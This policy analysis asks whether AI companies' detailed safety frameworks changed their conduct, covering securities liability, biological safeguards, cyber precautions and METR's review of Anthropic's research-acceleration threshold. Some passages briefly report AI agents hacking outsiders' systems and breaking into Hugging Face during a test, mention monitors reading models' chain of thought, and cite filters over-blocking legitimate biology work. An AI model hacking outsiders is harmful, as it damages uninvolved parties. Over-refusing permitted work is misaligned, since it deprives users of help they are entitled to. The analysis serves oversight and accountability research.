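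Two older cases suggest how courts might treat such statements. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive violated the ethics code that the company had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because it considered such codes inherently aspirational. Investors had more success against Massey Energy, which they sued after an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had published specific injury rates as evidence of its safety record, and the investors alleged that those rates were false. A court let the case proceed, and the investors won a $265 million settlement.

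A frontier safety framework could resemble either case. "We aim to keep risks low" is close to Hewlett-Packard's code, while a published figure for how often a filter blocks dangerous requests is closer to Massey's injury rates. The US Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015) also matters for Risk Reports, because they consist largely of opinions. The court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. By similar reasoning, Anthropic could mislead investors by calling a risk low while withholding a major test result that suggested otherwise.

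Securities law is limited as a safety measure because it compensates investors for losses on their shares. If Anthropic broke its policy to release a dangerous model and the share price rose, investors would have no loss to recover. They might sue after a disaster, but the policy would already have failed to prevent it.

### Does liability encourage companies to write less?

All these routes make exact promises riskier for a company than vague ones. A cautious lawyer would suggest replacing "will" with "may", or leaving the sentence out. Leaving it out can be safer still, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie* (2024) that investors can't use the main rule against securities fraud to sue over a pure omission, as opposed to a half-truth.

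The compliance documents offer some evidence of this caution, but not proof. OpenAI left its firmest rule on halting development out of the document it wrote for regulators. But it copied over exact thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and much of the loose wording on outside experts was already in the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 also limits how much a company can leave out, since a framework must address every subject the law lists.

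Keeping two documents may help keep the RSP detailed. If every sentence of the RSP were enforceable, Anthropic would have a strong reason to cut its dated goals and its frank discussion of what it can't guarantee, both of which help readers judge the company. The drawback is that Anthropic can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking California's law.

Legislators could avoid the problem by writing the important duties themselves. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal rules that would do some of this, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, risk assessments would cover internal training and use, and training or deployment could be blocked if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Companies that followed the rules would still be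 liable for harm.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed, though. In June, it argued that Congress shouldn't override state law without putting a rigorous federal system in its place. But Calvin objected that a draft bill the company later shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the draft had some stronger provisions than a rival bill, but would displace so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

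## Has the more detailed policy produced stricter conduct?

Anthropic has taken several costly precautions, but its policy clearly required only one of them, the safeguards it added against biological weapons in 2025. In 2026 it kept its Mythos models from the general public for about four months because of their hacking abilities, and later postponed training its next model. The policy doesn't seem to have required either step. OpenAI also went beyond its own framework in August 2026, when it paused some of its work on Astra.

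A careful company might have taken all of these precautions under any policy. A precaution is evidence that detailed wording led to stricter conduct only if the wording required it or made it more likely.

### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give novices serious help with biological weapons, though it hadn't established this. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company's modelling suggested that a user might manage to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

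Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution, but the policy in force that month largely required them. Anthropic could deploy a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Nobody had proved Opus 4 dangerous, but Anthropic still had to add the safeguards if it couldn't argue that the model was far enough from the threshold.

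Of the cases from 2025 and 2026, this is the best evidence that exact wording can bind a company. The rule settled in advance what Anthropic would do if the evidence was unclear, which is when a company is freest to pick a convenient answer. Anthropic still had to judge how far was far enough, but it couldn't treat its own uncertainty as a reason to carry on as before.

The follow-up assessment is weaker evidence. Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" a need for ASL-4 safeguards, but it had recently dropped its promise that the ASL-4 tests would be defined by then. Obsolete noted that the policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic did what the text required, but readers had no published test to check its conclusion against.

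OpenAI faced a similar decision eight weeks later. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Its framework required safeguards before release once the High label was applied, but applying the label in a doubtful case was OpenAI's choice.

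Google DeepMind's nearest case was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August. According to its model card, the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the warning level below the Critical Capability Level. Google added safeguards and kept testing. Its framework called for a response at the alert threshold but let the company choose the response.

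All three companies strengthened their protections within about ten weeks, each for a model that it hadn't shown to have crossed the relevant capability threshold. Their policies differed greatly in how precisely they addressed uncertainty, but the companies made similar decisions. The most likely reason is that their models had reached similar abilities at about the same time. Anthropic's early example may also have made it harder for the other two to do less.

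Anthropic may have gone further since then. Mowshowitz reproduces a reply to Nathan Calvin in which Dario Amodei says that the company's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them. Amodei adds that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. He is defending his own company, but customers could contradict him if he were wrong. The policy's most concrete minimum for filters also concerns biological weapons, and Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company build those filters. In this area, at least, exact wording does seem to be connected to strict conduct.

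### Cyberattacks in 2026

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model, but a model doesn't count as Critical just because OpenAI can't rule that out. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, it could have kept the model at High while it tested further. Instead, it introduced much of the protection that a Critical model would need.

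OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and alert security staff to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls.

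Some of this overlapped with the duties OpenAI already had for models rated High, but the pause went further than the text required.

OpenAI's duties became clearer on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Its framework then required safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk, but did not specify what form they should take. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber features to a small group of testers, a restriction the company chose itself.

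In February, under the same wording that applied in August, OpenAI had been much less cautious. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project accused it of skipping a required safeguard. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, but the incident gave the company an obvious reason to be more careful with its next powerful hacking model.

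Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to limit the release of Mythos. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 and offered them only to a limited set of partners working on cyberdefence. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting.

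Anthropic used a similar arrangement in November. It released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

| | OpenAI and Astra | Anthropic and Mythos |
| --- | --- | --- |
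| Cyber threshold in the company's policy | The most exact of the three | None |
| What prompted the precautions | Test results near the Critical threshold | The company's own concern about hacking |
| Time before wider release | About four weeks from the first warning | About four months from having the first models |
| Access to the strongest cyber abilities | A small group of testers | Selected partners at first, later vetted organisations |

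The two periods aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had been developing Astra for some time before it issued its warning. But the company without a threshold was clearly capable of a long, expensive delay, and both companies eventually restricted access in much the same way.

Mowshowitz agrees that decisions such as the Mythos delay cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The delay also protected people only from misuse by customers. Some of the complaints Amodei was answering concerned incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic first blamed these incidents on misconfiguration, but it later walked this back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

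A cyber threshold might not have made Anthropic delay Mythos any longer. But it would have given outsiders a written standard for judging whether the safeguards in June were good enough, and a way to object if the company later released a more dangerous model faster.

### How Anthropic met its automated research threshold

Anthropic's most precise threshold became relevant in autumn 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares. It covers AI systems that speed up AI research enough to double the normal rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account changed from one filing to the next.

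| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first public IPO filing warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past |
| 5 November | METR published its findings on how fast Anthropic was progressing |
| 9 November | The system card for Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
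| 10 November | A second amended filing said that Anthropic had met the threshold |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares began trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announced a delay to training and a waiting period for new models |

The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible. The system card assessed one model, while the filing drew on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows this because Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling. Zinner explains that this wording is useful because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmark scores show it, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late.

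But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. That part was presumably the automated research threshold, in which case Anthropic had already disclosed the decision on 10 November. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of the decision from a legal filing before Anthropic published anything about it under the policy.

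### What METR found

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the automated research threshold. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions, among other things.

For the second review, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. By METR's best estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

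As part of its evidence, METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

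METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. People answered these polls with little effort, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

The threshold, two years of normal progress in one year, fell in the middle of the uncertainty about how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, which would leave the company about 11 days of normal progress short of the threshold after a year. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to the threshold.

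In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Observers disagreed about October too. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he found progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores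 weren't METR's main evidence, just the only part Anthropic hadn't redacted.

The threshold's wording also makes it hard to apply, because Anthropic has to compare its progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have raised it by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which isn't a doubling. This is a rough calculation from uncertain estimates, but it shows that people could agree on METR's main figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

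Outsiders can't resolve the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy about this particular danger, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement on the threshold that matters most in Anthropic's policy.

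The exact definition still improved the debate. METR could check the claim that acceleration was below a factor of 2 against Anthropic's private report, and point out that the report's figures came very close to 2. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for "substantial" acceleration, METR would have had much less to check.

### Which of the November steps the policy required

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had recently paused the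 general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". A comparison with version 3.4 of the policy mostly bears him out:

| Step | Did the policy require it? |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosing on 10 November that it had met the threshold | Not by that date; the next Risk Report must discuss the threshold, but isn't due until about February 2027 |
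| Letting METR review the August Risk Report | No, because Anthropic had concluded that no model met the threshold |
| Recording and analysing all critical AI development | The policy includes this as a plan, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop work if it is late |
| Delaying pre-training until January | Only if one of the two competitive situations in the policy's appendix applied |
| Waiting 14 days before using new models for AI research | No |
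| Pausing the general release of new models | Only if one of the same two situations applied |

Anthropic doesn't seem to think that the appendix applied. Amodei said that the company delayed training "proactively", to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't easily test this view. Whether Anthropic had a duty to delay depends on when it expected a model that meets the threshold and on how close its rivals were. The filing doesn't give a date for the future models, and Anthropic knows more about its rivals than it publishes.

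The threshold may still have influenced these decisions. Anthropic was assessing its position against the policy during the same weeks, and McCandlish had promised new safety measures and a report on where it stood. A written threshold can make managers confront a problem at a particular moment even if it doesn't specify a response. But in September, before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, so that campaign could have caused the delay instead.

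The policy was least effective on the safeguards that Anthropic had planned for this point. Anthropic intended to record all its critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its Roadmap set a target date of 1 January 2027 for this work. Anthropic announced more than seven weeks before that date that it had met the threshold, and the goal was still open in late November.

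Rodriguez wants Anthropic to do what it said it would do, which she takes to include security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. The current policy only recommends that level of security to the industry and doesn't commit Anthropic to it. Her reading is understandable, because the policy sets the recommendations beside Anthropic's own plans, and under the previous policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered binding security requirements.

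The 14-day wait is exact but short. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks it should be. The effect of the wait depends on how often Anthropic produces new models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or one every month or two, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the cycle. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they will lose much less than two weeks' work.

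The six-week delay probably matters more. Amodei says it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that Anthropic still had a lot of security work to do when its models were already speeding up its research.

Anthropic also promised in September to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and has since started to work with them inside the company. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered it, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Here again, a public promise outside the policy went further than the policy, and the company had some freedom to interpret that promise afterwards.

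### Other explanations, and a larger sample

These few decisions are not enough to separate the effect of a policy from everything else that differed. The models had different abilities, and the companies assessed them months apart. OpenAI acted on Astra just after a serious breach, and Anthropic met its threshold during a record share sale. Neither of the 2026 cases involved Google DeepMind. Companies also tend to publicize the precautions they take, while a decision that a model is just below a threshold may go unnoticed.

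Commercial pressure could have made Anthropic's conduct either stricter or looser. Observer reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Delay is expensive for a company with bills that large. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, and may benefit from looking responsible. According to Techkoll, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, alleges that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while telling potential investors that the same technology is its competitive advantage.

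A larger study avoids some of these problems because it compares companies that all made nearly the same promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations.

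The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, gathered by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Leaks and press reports didn't count, so a company that kept a promise privately would score zero for it.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic and Google each scored at least 60%, the average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Anthropic already had a more detailed safety policy than OpenAI or Google, but OpenAI scored higher for documenting what it had done about these promises.

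Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The other five, including the three developers, earned only 8 of a possible 15 points between them on the three questions. Some of the missing points may reflect sensible secrecy, since describing defences in detail could help an attacker.

Wang and colleagues found the commitments often too vague to show what a company had to do. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", with no explanation of what would count as empowering them. The researchers had to write their own criteria before they could score any company. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

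That recommendation would make conduct easier to judge, but the scores suggest that the company itself matters. Sixteen companies accepted almost the same wording, with no penalties, yet the share of their commitments they could show they had carried out ranged from 13% to 83%.
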